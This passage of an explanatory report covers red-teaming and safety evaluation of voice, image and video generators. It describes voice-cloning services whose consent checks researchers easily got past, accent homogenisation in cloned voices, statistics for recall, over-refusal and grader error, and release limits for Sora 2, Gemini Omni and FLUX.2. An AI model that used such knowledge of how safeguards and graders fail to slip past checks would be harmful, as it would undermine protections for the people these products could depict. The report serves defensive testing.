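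|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | The user's own declaration | No |
| Speechify | The user's own declaration | Yes |
| PlayHT | The user's own declaration | Yes |
| Lovo | The user's own declaration | Yes |
| Descript | A spoken phrase | Yes |
| Resemble AI | A spoken phrase | No |

Three services therefore had neither a technical consent check nor much information for tracing a fraudster. Four services made no technical attempt to verify consent, but NBC Miami counts five whose safeguards the researchers easily got past, because it includes Resemble AI, which did attempt a check. A count that includes failed checks is more useful to a buyer comparing products.

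Brookman recommends collecting payment details, marking generated audio so that others can detect it, and blocking both scam phrases and the voices of influential people. Biometric Update reports that one of the companies already blocked hundreds of public figures' voices. This may help prevent a fake presidential speech, but it doesn't stop a scammer from cloning the voice of someone's grandson. Blocking scam phrases protects more people, but a bank may need the same phrases for a recorded fraud warning. Testers should therefore include such a warning in their over-refusal tests.

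These services may have changed since March 2025, but a new safeguard needs testing before anyone counts it as an improvement. By July 2026, Speechify's consent process included a script for the speaker to read, but the Consumer Federation of America alleged that month that the process still didn't verify consent and that the service failed to block fraudulent text. The group campaigns for consumers and was asking regulators to act against Speechify, so its allegations aren't neutral findings, but they are specific enough for an independent tester to check.

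### When a willing speaker gets the wrong voice

Everything above treats an accurate clone as the danger, but people who clone their own voice to dub a lecture or replace failing speech want the copy to sound like them. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues found in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer* (May 2026) that cloned voices often don't sound like the original speaker.

The researchers recorded 86 non-native English speakers in the United States reading a standard passage. Three cloning models, including one from ElevenLabs, copied the voices. Each model received a recording of the speaker reading one sentence and generated the next, so it couldn't repeat the original recording. 177 listeners then rated real and cloned clips of the same sentences without being told which were which.

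The listeners thought the clones sounded more like native English speakers. Accent-classification software detected a shift towards dominant varieties, such as American and British English, and classified every clone from one model as one of these. The voices also became harder to tell apart. A program trained on some of each person's sentences recognised the speaker of a new sentence 85% of the time with real recordings, but only 53% with clones. Giving the models about 37 seconds of speech instead of a single sentence didn't remove the changes in style.

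The harm here is that a woman who wanted to keep her own voice gets a more standard one, and people may come to expect everyone to sound that way. Testers looking for misuse would miss this, because the speaker has consented, the words are harmless, and the clip may sound excellent. Hutiri and colleagues list this kind of homogenisation among harms to people whom speech generators exclude. Zhou and colleagues show that it can also happen to people whom the system appears to serve well.

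Some speakers might prefer the new accent, but they should be able to choose it. The study didn't ask speakers or their families whether the clones sounded right, and it included no native speakers for comparison. To fill both gaps, a developer could include native speakers among its volunteers, play each volunteer their own clone, and ask them and someone who knows them what has changed.

Listeners also said they would trust the clones more than the real voices and would be more comfortable having an intimate conversation with them. A scammer's target who knows the speaker well might become suspicious if the accent is missing, while a stranger might find the same clone more convincing. Tests for fraud should therefore include both people who know the speaker and strangers.

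Developers may even have missed accent problems because of how they tested. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on the English voices of 27 people from a wide range of countries and found that it did only slightly, and not significantly, worse than with three of OpenAI's stock voices. But OpenAI produced the test questions in those 27 voices with Voice Engine, its cloning model. Zhou and colleagues didn't study Voice Engine, but if it weakens accents as the other models do, the cloned voices were easier for GPT-4o than its users' real speech would be. OpenAI could have avoided this doubt by paying the 27 people to read the questions aloud.

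## Turning findings into numbers

To measure how often a failure happens and check whether a fix has worked, a red team has to turn its findings into a test it can rerun on each new version.

### From a find to a repeatable test

Suppose a tester of the picture-book app asks for a story about visiting Grandma in hospital, and Grandma looks dead in one of the pictures. The team could build a test from this in six steps:

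1. Save the request, the picture and the product version. Write similar requests, such as stories about a sick brother or a dog at the vet, and add some that the app should handle easily, such as a story about a girl who becomes a nurse.
2. Label each request by use (a bedtime story) and by the policy it tests (frightening content).
3. Generate several pictures for each request, because the same words can produce a different result each time.
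4. Have a grader apply a written rule to decide which pictures are unacceptable.
5. Run the safeguards on all the pictures, including the acceptable ones, and record what they block.
6. Repeat after every change. The team can try a new filter on the saved pictures, but it has to generate new pictures to test a new model.

OpenAI built its Sora 2 evaluation in much the same way, labelling each red-team prompt by use and policy area before generating any videos. The labelling can expose gaps in the rules. Ahmad and colleagues say a key challenge is working out which findings existing policies cover. If no policy applies, the company has to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. A team that drops these findings will measure only the harms it had already thought of. If the picture-book app forbids only gore and nudity, for example, the picture of Grandma breaks no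 rule and would be left out.

A developer can turn a few red-teaming findings into a large test. DALL·E 3's testers found gaps in its protection against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model either refused each bad request or rewrote it acceptably before DALL·E 3 drew anything. This test was easy to repeat, but it checked only the text, so it couldn't have caught the suggestive pictures that an early version of DALL·E 3 made of people at a picnic from a harmless prompt.

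The team should rerun the whole test after a fix, including the cases that passed. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who used repeated rounds of red-teaming and fixing on Microsoft's Phi-3 models, warn that a fix can introduce new risks.

### Recall and safe output

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, recall was 96.1% in standard mode (658 of 685 forbidden pictures) and only 87.5% in thinking mode. Yet safe output, the share of all pictures with a safe outcome, was about 99% in both. A simple formula explains this:

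share of pictures that break the rules and reach the user = share that break the rules × (1 − recall)

For standard mode, that is 22.0% × 3.94%, or 0.87%. For thinking mode, it is 6.7% × 12.5%, or 0.84%.

Safe output is closer to what users experience, but it doesn't show how much depends on the model itself producing acceptable pictures. The team also needs to know the recall to see what could happen if the model stopped doing so. Suppose someone found a way to stop the thinking model from turning bad requests into acceptable pictures, so that it broke the rules as often as standard mode did. If recall stayed at 87.5%, 2.75% of its pictures would break the rules and reach the user, more than three times as many as before.

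Neither figure measures over-refusal, and the Images 2.0 card gives no separate rate for it.

### Why Images 2.0 has two different scores

For the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI tested its two new models, Sunburst and Flare, alongside Images 2.0. The table shows the share of hostile prompts that led the system to display a forbidden image.

| Policy | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
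| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

None of the differences in this table is statistically significant, including the overall one, where Sunburst looks a third safer than Images 2.0. OpenAI used a paired test, which considers only the prompts on which two models got different results. In the sexual row, the percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst. At best, Sunburst fixed three failures and added none. If neither model were really better, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time, as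 often as three coin tosses all land on the same side.

OpenAI did find significant differences elsewhere. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 77.0% of prompts, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0, and the safeguards blocked fewer of its attempts (21.9% against 23.1%). OpenAI made 60 such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so chance alone could have produced about three significant results. It found twelve, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

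The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is nearly double the 0.87% calculated from its April card. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The prompts may have been harder, the grader stricter or the safeguards set differently. The counting method also changed. In April, OpenAI let the model generate every picture and then worked out which ones the checks would have caught. In September, it sorted prompts by outcome, and no picture appeared on the screen when a prompt was blocked.

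In the side-by-side test, the newer model appeared to do better than the older one, but the evidence was too weak to be sure. The headline figures, 0.87% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Sunburst, would make the newer model look worse. When a developer changes its test, it should run the old model again on the new test, as OpenAI did here, and readers should compare only the results from that run.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing equally well. They criticise a study of language models that gave one attack 392 attempts per request and another only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the first attack could have a higher success rate without being any better.

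Some image generators make several pictures per request. If each picture has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rules, a set of eight has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one that does. A company that counts bad pictures will therefore report a much lower rate than one that counts requests with at least one bad picture, even if their products are identical.

### How many harmless videos get blocked

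For Sora 2, OpenAI published recall and the share of allowed content that its output checks let through. The last column below converts that share into wrongly blocked videos.

| Category | Forbidden videos blocked | Allowed videos passed | Allowed videos blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 38 |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 24 |
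| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 30 |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 13 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 9 |

The two scores in the first row look equally good, but they apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose a product receives a million requests and 1% of them would produce forbidden sexual videos. OpenAI doesn't publish the real share.

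| | Would break the rules | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,604 | 37,620 |
| Passed | 396 | 952,380 |

The checks miss 396 forbidden videos and block 37,620 allowed ones. Only about one block in five is correct. If 0.1% of requests broke the rules, about one block in 40 would be correct. A company that suspended accounts after a single block would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

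These totals don't forecast results in real use, because real traffic differs from test prompts. OpenAI started with hostile prompts, and the allowed videos in its test probably came from those too. If so, many would be borderline cases, and the checks should make fewer mistakes with ordinary videos, such as one of a birthday party. The figures also cover only the checks on finished videos. Sora 2 also had prompt checks, which could block a request earlier, either correctly or by mistake.

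To measure over-refusal properly, a team needs allowed requests that resemble forbidden ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, had a language model write 4,600 of these for image generators, including one for a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. They also had it turn a sample of them into 1,785 harmful prompts. A developer who loosens a filter can use test sets like these to see how many more harmless prompts get through, and how many more harmful ones.

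Among the systems tested in one study, those that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The models are now old, but one result is still useful for planning tests. DALL·E 3 refused 88% of harmless prompts in one privacy category through ChatGPT, but only 7.5% through the developer interface. An over-refusal rate therefore applies only to the product tested, and a company can't assume that its own app will behave like the best-known app built on the same model.

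### What a small test can't rule out

Suppose a team generates 50 pictures from a prompt, as Microsoft did in its gender-bias test, and finds nothing harmful. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 50 harmless pictures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance is still 5% when the failure rate is just under 6%, so the team can't rule out a rate near 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million.

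A 0% failure rate can mislead when a test uses few prompts. The percentages in the extremism row of the Images 2.5 table could come from as few as 39 prompts. If they did, the 0.00% for the new models would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%, and the 2.56% for Images 2.0 would reflect a single failing picture.

Error bars would help, but the most common formula fails just when a team needs it. For a failure rate *p* measured in *n* trials, it gives

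*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

When a test finds no failures, the standard formula gives a range from zero to zero, as if the product were certainly perfect. With one failure in 50, the range is −1.9% to 5.9%, though a failure rate can't be negative. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One is the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the result. For one failure in 50, it runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. They also recommend calculating each category separately, because thousands of prompts about violence don't measure how often the product fails on extremism.

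Repeating prompts adds less information than testing the same number of new ones. OpenAI reran its 3,112 prompts to get 6,944 pictures in thinking mode. Two pictures from one prompt are likely to fail or succeed together, so a calculation that treats them as independent tests overstates the result's precision. Bowyer and colleagues describe methods that account for this.

When a failure is too rare to find by running more tests, a team can try to estimate how likely it is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it usually didn't. They then used the ten riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

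A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the researchers tested language models, not media generators. The method also assumes that real users send the same kinds of requests as testers. Still, a team with a fixed budget could borrow the idea by generating hundreds of pictures from its ten most worrying prompts, instead of spending equal effort on prompts that have never come close to causing a failure.

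### When the grader is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the grader is right. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens when it isn't:

measured rate = (share of bad outputs that the grader flags × true rate) + (share of good outputs that it flags × (1 − true rate))

In one example, two systems both fail half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each one's outputs. Yet the measured failure rates are 60% for the first and 46% for the second, because the grader tends to be too strict with the first and too lenient with the second. Readers can't spot this if a developer reports only its grader's overall accuracy.

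False alarms inflate the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose 1% of pictures break the rules, and the grader flags 90% of those along with 2% of the harmless ones. The measured rate will be 0.9% + 1.98%, or 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate.

A lenient grader causes the opposite problem. In the standard-mode test of Images 2.0, the grader accepted 2,427 pictures. If it was wrong about 1% of them, and the safeguards had passed those too, the number of missed pictures would rise from 27 to 51. The grader and the safeguards judge pictures against the same policies, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements on each picture, which should reduce random errors but won't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

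The choice of grader can change the result a great deal, and a team that doesn't check its grader against human labels may learn little about its product. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements. Three automated classifiers matched their final labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models that can judge images. The models generally did well on explicit harm but worse on politically or culturally sensitive pictures. GPT-5.2, for example, correctly answered 87% of the questions about harm and fairness but only 42% of those about political content. The political scores appear to be based on only 19 questions, so the exact figure means little, but even the best models scored lower on political content than overall.

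Zhao and colleagues also found that the judges were about 10 percentage points less accurate when a picture didn't match its prompt. In the cases they got wrong, the judges usually chose the answer that fitted the prompt, even though they hadn't seen the prompt. Such pictures may be harder to judge, but this weakness is worrying in tests of ordinary use, where the harm is often something nobody asked for. A team can check its grader for this weakness by including some pictures with an unrequested injury or insult in the background.

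Graders can also be unreliable on the outputs that red teams care about most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several text graders with human labels on language models' responses to attacks and found that the graders were only slightly better than chance on average. People labeled only responses that another model had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals. Even so, a team that tries thousands of attacks and keeps whatever its grader flags will collect many outputs that were flagged by mistake.

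Graders may also fail to adapt when a policy changes. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as graders and found that they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with their existing one. A grader might, for example, have kept applying OpenAI's old policy on public figures after the company changed it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which tested graders for AI agents, found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts. Before using a grader with a new policy, the team should test it on some cases where the right verdict has changed and some where it hasn't.

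Human raters make mistakes too. In the Adversarial Nibbler competition, Quaye and colleagues measured their trained raters' average accuracy at 92% for images and 82% for prompts. But people can explain their judgments and notice harms that the grading rule left out, so they should check a random sample of the automated grader's work. The sample has to include images that the grader accepted, or nobody will find the harmful ones it missed.

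The team should also be careful about reporting raw agreement between a grader and people, because if 95% of the pictures are harmless, a grader that accepts everything will agree with people 95% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance, which would give this grader a score of zero.

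### Keeping test cases out of training

A developer that trains its safeguards on the test prompts will get a better score without necessarily making the product safer. This can happen by accident, because the same prompts are useful for both training and testing. Parrish, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Adversarial Nibbler*, announced that the competition's data would be open for model training as well as safety evaluation. The data are now public, so later models may have been trained on them.

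The Sora 2 card leaves a similar doubt. OpenAI used red-teaming both to adjust the safeguards and to gather prompts for the evaluation, but it doesn't say whether it kept the two sets of prompts separate. If they overlapped, the published recall would overstate how well the safeguards catch attacks that OpenAI hadn't seen.

The picture-book team should assign each original find to either training or testing before a language model writes many variations on it. Separating the prompts at random afterwards isn't enough, because the team might train a filter on the story about Grandma in hospital and then test it on one about Grandpa in hospital.

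Even a private test set, such as the one a separate group at Google kept for Veo 3, can become less informative if developers keep adjusting the product to raise its score. The team can add newly found prompts each quarter and report the results for new and old prompts separately. If the product does well on the old prompts but badly on the new ones, it has probably improved less than its total score suggests.

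### Small groups in a large average

Suppose a video generator receives 10,000 test requests, 200 of them in Welsh, and produces harmful results for 20% of the Welsh requests and 1% of the others. That is 138 failures, or 1.4% overall. A manager who sees only the average would not know that the failure rate is much higher for Welsh speakers. Eliminating the Welsh failures would lower the average by only 0.4 percentage points, so a team judged on that average has little reason to work on them.

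Reporting each group separately solves this only if each has enough tests. If 20 Welsh prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 14%. The team should therefore give small groups a larger share of the tests than their share of users, and weight the results afterwards if it also wants an overall figure.

Averaging the graders' opinions can also hide one group's views. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 pictures from Adversarial Nibbler, together with their prompts. They then simulated a company relying on five raters from one group or five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels would each probably flag for bias between 24 and 28 pictures that the other raters would pass.

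That is only about 6% of the 450 pictures in the bias category, and the share would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose pictures that people disagreed about. But these are the pictures a company would approve without knowing that many people in one group object to them. Raters trained in safety policy and two automated classifiers also missed many of the bias problems that the wider group of raters saw.

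A cheaper option would be to have a model imitate raters from each group. When Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small model, describing the group to the model raised the average correlation between its ratings and the group's real ratings from 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. A larger model might do better, but a team would need ratings from real people in each group to find out.

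## Deciding what to release, to whom and with what limits

Test results show a developer how often a product fails, but somebody still has to decide whether to release it and on what terms. Suppose an invented video editor can change what people say in an uploaded clip. A tester uploads a video of a colleague, who has agreed to this, and gets a convincing clip in which she admits taking a bribe. The finding should then go through five steps:

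1. The tester records the upload, the request, the result and the product version, and notes who would suffer. Here that is the colleague and anyone who believes the clip.
2. The team rates the finding on a scale it agreed before testing began, so that nobody can bend the scale to fit the launch date.
3. The team assigns it, with a deadline, to a named person who has the authority and time to change the product.
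4. After the fix, testers repeat the original request, try new ones like it, and check that harmless edits, such as removing a cough, still work.
5. A manager writes down what risk remains, and either accepts it or stops the release.

Teams can easily skip the last step, because a successful retest seems to complete the work. But if 300 new attempts produce no false confession, the true success rate could still be about 1%. If users make 2,000 such attempts a month, up to 20 may succeed. The manager should sign a statement that includes that number.

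One weakness may need more than one fix. When Microsoft's red team found the outdated component in a video-processing application, the people running the service updated it and cut it off from the network. The update removed the known fault, and the isolation limits the damage from undiscovered ones. For retesting, Microsoft's RAMPART tool turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to IT Brief Australia.

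Some risk will always remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow a goal from computer security: make an attack take more effort or money than it is worth to the attacker. This works for fraud, since a scammer will look for an easier tool. It works less well for image abuse, because a man who wants to humiliate his ex-wife may be willing to spend a weekend on it. It doesn't apply to benign users, because they aren't attacking the system.

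### Who can stop a launch

Microsoft's red team leaves repairs to the product teams. The people who know the software fix it, and the testers have no reason to play down a fault to save themselves work. But the product team has a launch date to meet, so it might block only the exact request the tester used and call the fault fixed. The red team should therefore retest the software after the repair.

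Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing under an international reporting scheme, describes the red team that tests the company's highest-risk systems as centralised and independent. Red-teaming also helps Microsoft decide whether a system is suitable for a given setting. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a separate central process that verifies, before release, that teams have dealt with the risks appropriately.

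Google's published accounts are clearer about who decides. According to its Veo 3 report, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews a model's test results to make release decisions. In February 2026, Google described a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases", with further reviews for the applications that use each model. The application reviews matter because people who review only the model can't know, for example, that a team will put it in a children's app.

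A body that approves releases can presumably refuse them, which gives it more power than a red team that only reports. The forum is separate from the product's developers, but its independence is limited because it belongs to the company that profits from the launch. Google's description doesn't name the forum's members or mention any model it has turned down. A published refusal, with reasons, would be good evidence that the forum can resist commercial pressure. A small company without such a body could give one person the power to delay a launch, make sure that person's pay doesn't depend on the launch date, and record the reason whenever someone overrules them.

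### What the decision-makers can choose

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The protection stays with the model wherever it runs | It takes time and can damage harmless abilities |
| Add or tighten a filter | The developer can change it quickly and vary it by country or age | It blocks some harmless work, and people who run the model themselves can remove it |
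| Remove a feature | Nobody has to judge each request | Honest users lose the feature too |
| Limit who has access | The developer knows its users and can ban them | It shuts out people without an employer or institution behind them |
| Release in stages | An unexpected failure hurts fewer people | The first users may behave differently from later ones |
| Set limits by age | Adults keep what children shouldn't have | The developer has to know or guess people's ages |
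| Label the output | Viewers get a warning, and legitimate users lose very little | People can crop or strip labels |
| Do not release | It prevents harm that no other measure can control | Everyone loses the benefits, and a rival may release something similar |

Developers should choose measures that help the person at risk. A label could stop viewers from believing a fake flood warning, but it does little for a woman in a fake nude, who may be humiliated even if everyone knows the picture is fake. Developers usually combine several measures, and they can keep a limit that their latest test doesn't strictly require, as OpenAI did with the biological safeguards for Images 2.5.

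### Sora 2's launch limits

OpenAI used most of these measures when it launched Sora 2 in September 2025.

| Limit at launch | Whom it mainly protected | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access by invitation | Anyone an unexpected failure might hurt, inside or outside the app | People waiting for an invitation |
| No video-to-video generation, in which users upload a clip and get an altered version | People in footage that someone else has | Film-makers with consenting actors |
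| Restrictions on uploaded pictures of realistic people | People in photographs that someone else has | Families animating old photographs |
| No public figures in videos made from text | Politicians, celebrities and viewers | Satirists |
| Real people's likenesses only if they opted in | The depicted person | Users who wanted to include a friend outside the app |
| Stricter filters for users who might be under 18, and for uploads that might show a child | Young users and depicted children | Teenagers making serious films about violence; adults who look young |
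| A public feed suitable for teenagers | Young viewers | Adults with mature work to show |

The limits on uploads and on public figures dealt with different dangers. A video generator may have learned famous faces from its training data, so a name can be enough to reproduce one. It is much less likely to have learned what a user's neighbour looks like, so it would need a photograph or video to copy. OpenAI could therefore protect most private people by restricting uploads, without having to recognise them.

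According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), people who opted in to the use of their likeness chose who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also set conditions on how they appeared, such as always wearing a fedora. They could see, delete or report any video that included their likeness, even other users' unpublished drafts. Access to drafts was especially useful because people often learn about a video of themselves only after it has spread. However, deleting a video from the app wouldn't remove copies that someone had already downloaded.

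OpenAI set age-based limits on Sora for users, the people depicted and viewers. Children under 13 couldn't use it, and users who seemed to be under 18 got stricter filters. If a classifier detected a possible child in an upload, the limits on the resulting videos were even tighter. The filters for young users depended on age prediction, which OpenAI was still investing in. OpenAI meant the public feed to be suitable for teenagers regardless of who was watching, so it could also protect a 15-year-old whom the system mistook for an adult.

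Some of the protections for teenagers governed how people used the app rather than what the videos showed, so a red team that only generated videos would not test them. Adults couldn't start conversations with teenagers, and the app didn't recommend teenagers' profiles to adults. Parents could turn off direct messages, and by default teenagers could scroll continuously only for a limited time.

OpenAI reports that testing drew its attention to likeness and deception, but doesn't show which finding led to which limit. Testers of the first Sora had turned acceptable uploads into forbidden videos, which may explain why Sora 2 launched without video uploads. OpenAI was also vague about the remaining risk, writing that some violations "may still circumvent mitigations". It could have been more precise by citing its own figures, such as that its output checks missed 1.6% of forbidden sexual videos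 that used a person's likeness.

### The speech editing that Google held back

In May 2026, Google DeepMind restricted speech editing in Gemini Omni Flash "for now". According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, users could still make videos in their own voices through avatars, or digital versions of themselves. This distinction is sensible because consent is much less of a problem when users depict themselves.

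A restriction like this can fail if another feature allows the same result. By August, Google's instructions for developers ruled out voice editing. They also ruled out adding new dialogue to an uploaded video of someone talking. Without the second rule, a user who couldn't change a politician's answer could have added another sentence to it. Developers could still extend the clip if the person stayed silent, or add dialogue to a video that Omni had generated. Google lists these rules as limitations without explaining which are safety measures.

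Google also limits editing by region. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK can't edit videos they upload, and Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* adds some US states to the list. Google doesn't give a reason on either page. The limit depends on the user's location, so it doesn't protect a woman in Paris if someone in Brazil edits a video of her.

Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* that users of Google's video tool Vids can create an avatar from a single selfie and a short voice recording. Google allows only avatars of the account holder. Testers should find out what happens when one volunteer submits another's face and voice, as they would when testing consent checks for cloned voices.

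Holding back speech editing prevents a lecturer from correcting a wrong date in a recording and a charity from using Omni to dub an interview into another language, even if the speaker agrees. But the lecturer can record the sentence again, while someone shown in a faked confession can't undo the damage once the fake has spread. Speech editing has probably become more dangerous since May. Oberoi reports that November's Omni 1.2 Flash is supposed to have more natural speech and proper lip-syncing.

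Google was right to withhold the feature, but it hasn't published the test results behind the decision or the conditions for reversing it. It could, for example, commit to waiting until it can verify the speaker's consent. Without a condition like that, Google could release the feature simply because a rival has launched the same one.

### Adult content and satire

People who want looser limits point out that adults in many countries can legally make sexual pictures of invented people, and that satire often shows powerful people in scenes that never happened. Strict filters block such work, and the people who make it may not learn which rule they broke. In *Unexplained Rejections of Simple Video Edits by Gemini Omni Flash*, a user of Google's developer forum complained that Omni often refused to replace a character in a video with one from a still picture. The user couldn't tell whether a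 safety filter, a technical limit or a random error caused the refusals.

One complaint doesn't show how common such refusals are. Requests like this are hard to judge because a filter may be unable to tell a film-maker changing an actor from a teenager putting a classmate into a humiliating scene. People who want stricter limits argue that wrongly allowing the teenager's request harms the classmate, while a film-maker who is wrongly refused can try another tool.

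Part of this dispute comes from treating sexual images and satire alike. For sexual images, the depicted person's consent is a good dividing line. A service for adults could allow nudes of invented adults and refuse those of real people who haven't agreed. OpenAI banned both kinds in Sora 2, but its checks were better at blocking forbidden videos and allowing harmless ones when the videos involved a real person's likeness. That suggests a developer could enforce this line, although the two sets of videos may not have been equally difficult. The developer would also have to deal with invented people who happen to resemble real ones or look younger than 18.

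When judging satire, it makes more sense to ask whether viewers would mistake it for a record of something real than whether its target consented, because few politicians would agree to ridicule. A cartoon of a minister in a pram should be acceptable, but a realistic video of the same minister pocketing cash is much riskier, even if it is labelled as a joke, because someone can crop out the label. Developers therefore have good reason to be stricter with video than with drawings. OpenAI set stricter policies for Sora than for its image tools because Sora's output is more realistic and includes movement and sound. The case for satire is much weaker when the target is a private person, such as a classmate.

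Whatever limits a developer sets, it owes blocked users an explanation. OpenAI notified Sora users when it took action against them and let them respond. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes written notices and a right of appeal. A broad explanation, such as "this rule protects real people", would help an honest user without showing an attacker what to change.

### The same finding in three products

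The false confession to bribery would harm the colleague equally whichever product made it. But the right release decision depends on who can use the product, how widely a clip is likely to spread and what the developer can do afterwards.

A film studio could reasonably keep the feature. Perhaps 20 named editors would use it, on footage of actors who have signed contracts. The studio could require an actor's written permission for each changed line and keep a log of every edit. An angry employee might still abuse the tool, but the log would help identify them.

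An app for teenagers should leave out any feature that makes real people appear to say things they never said. A 14-year-old could use it at lunch to fake a video of a classmate, and half the school could see the video before the last lesson. A filter wouldn't solve this, because it can't detect which sentences will hurt. "I'm in love with Daniel" contains nothing offensive, but a fake video of a student saying it could make that student's life miserable for a year.

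The decision is harder for a model with downloadable weights, which are the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computer and delete any filter the developer supplied with it. The developer can't see what people make, ban them or recall their copies. It can remove the dangerous ability before publishing the weights, as far as training allows, or decide not to publish them. If it is unsure, it should first offer the model through its own service, because it can still publish the weights later.

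The European ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent is another reason for developers not to rely on such a filter. Deleting the filter may not count as a significant technical modification, so the provider could still be responsible for what the model produces without it.

### Releasing an image model's weights

Black Forest Labs, a start-up that makes image generators, released its FLUX.2 dev model in November 2025. The company says it hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test early, intermediate and final versions of its FLUX.2 models for weaknesses involving CSAM and NCII (Black Forest Labs, 2026). Testing at each stage can reveal whether later training has weakened an earlier protection, which matters because the company also made smaller, faster versions for people to run on their own computers.

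According to Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2 dev*, outside testers prompted the model with text alone, text with one uploaded picture, and text with several. The company used the results to train the model further before deciding on release. Under its *Responsible AI Development Policy*, the company also filters unsafe material out of its training data, with help from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. These measures suit downloadable weights because they change the model itself.

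Cinder also ran the same tests on other leading models with downloadable weights. A comparison like this can show how much danger a new release would add. If people can already download a model that is just as good at making fake nudes, withholding another one may prevent little harm. But a model can be safer than its rivals and still be too dangerous to publish. And if every developer compared itself only with the others, none would have much reason to improve.

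The developer has little control after publication. European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* lists the weights as a gated download under a non-commercial licence, so people need approval or have to accept terms before they can download them. The gate and the licence may discourage a law-abiding company, but they can't stop someone from passing on a copy. NVIDIA advises people who use the model to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls. An advertising studio may well follow that advice, but someone who downloaded the model to make fake nude images of a colleague won't.

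A developer has less control over a model it releases openly than over one it hosts, and Stability AI does both. On its hosted service, the company checks requests and uploads, and attaches data about each file's origin. Business customers can also give it an identifier for each of their users, which helps to trace abuse. Its openly released models don't attach origin data to the pictures they generate, and Stability AI acknowledges that this needs more work. Its terms require all users to be at least 18, but it can't check who is using a copy on a private laptop.

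The compromise on adult content also doesn't work for downloadable weights. A hosted service can allow nudes of invented adults and refuse to turn a real woman's photograph into one. When someone downloads a model that can both draw nudes and edit photographs, no one checks whether she has agreed. The developer therefore has to choose between keeping and removing the model's ability to produce any nudity. Removing it is better, even though that would inconvenience art teachers and illustrators who want to work privately, because keeping it would endanger people who can't opt out and may never have heard of the model.

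Some users will try to restore the ability by retraining the model, so outside testers should use lawful images of adults to measure how much work that takes. If it is easy, the developer should keep the model on its own servers.

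## Checking an exercise against what happened after release

Once a product is public, outsiders can compare the developer's account of its tests with what later goes wrong. To assess whether the exercise could have found a particular failure, they need to know when the developer tested, which version it used, which harms it tested for and whom the testers imitated.

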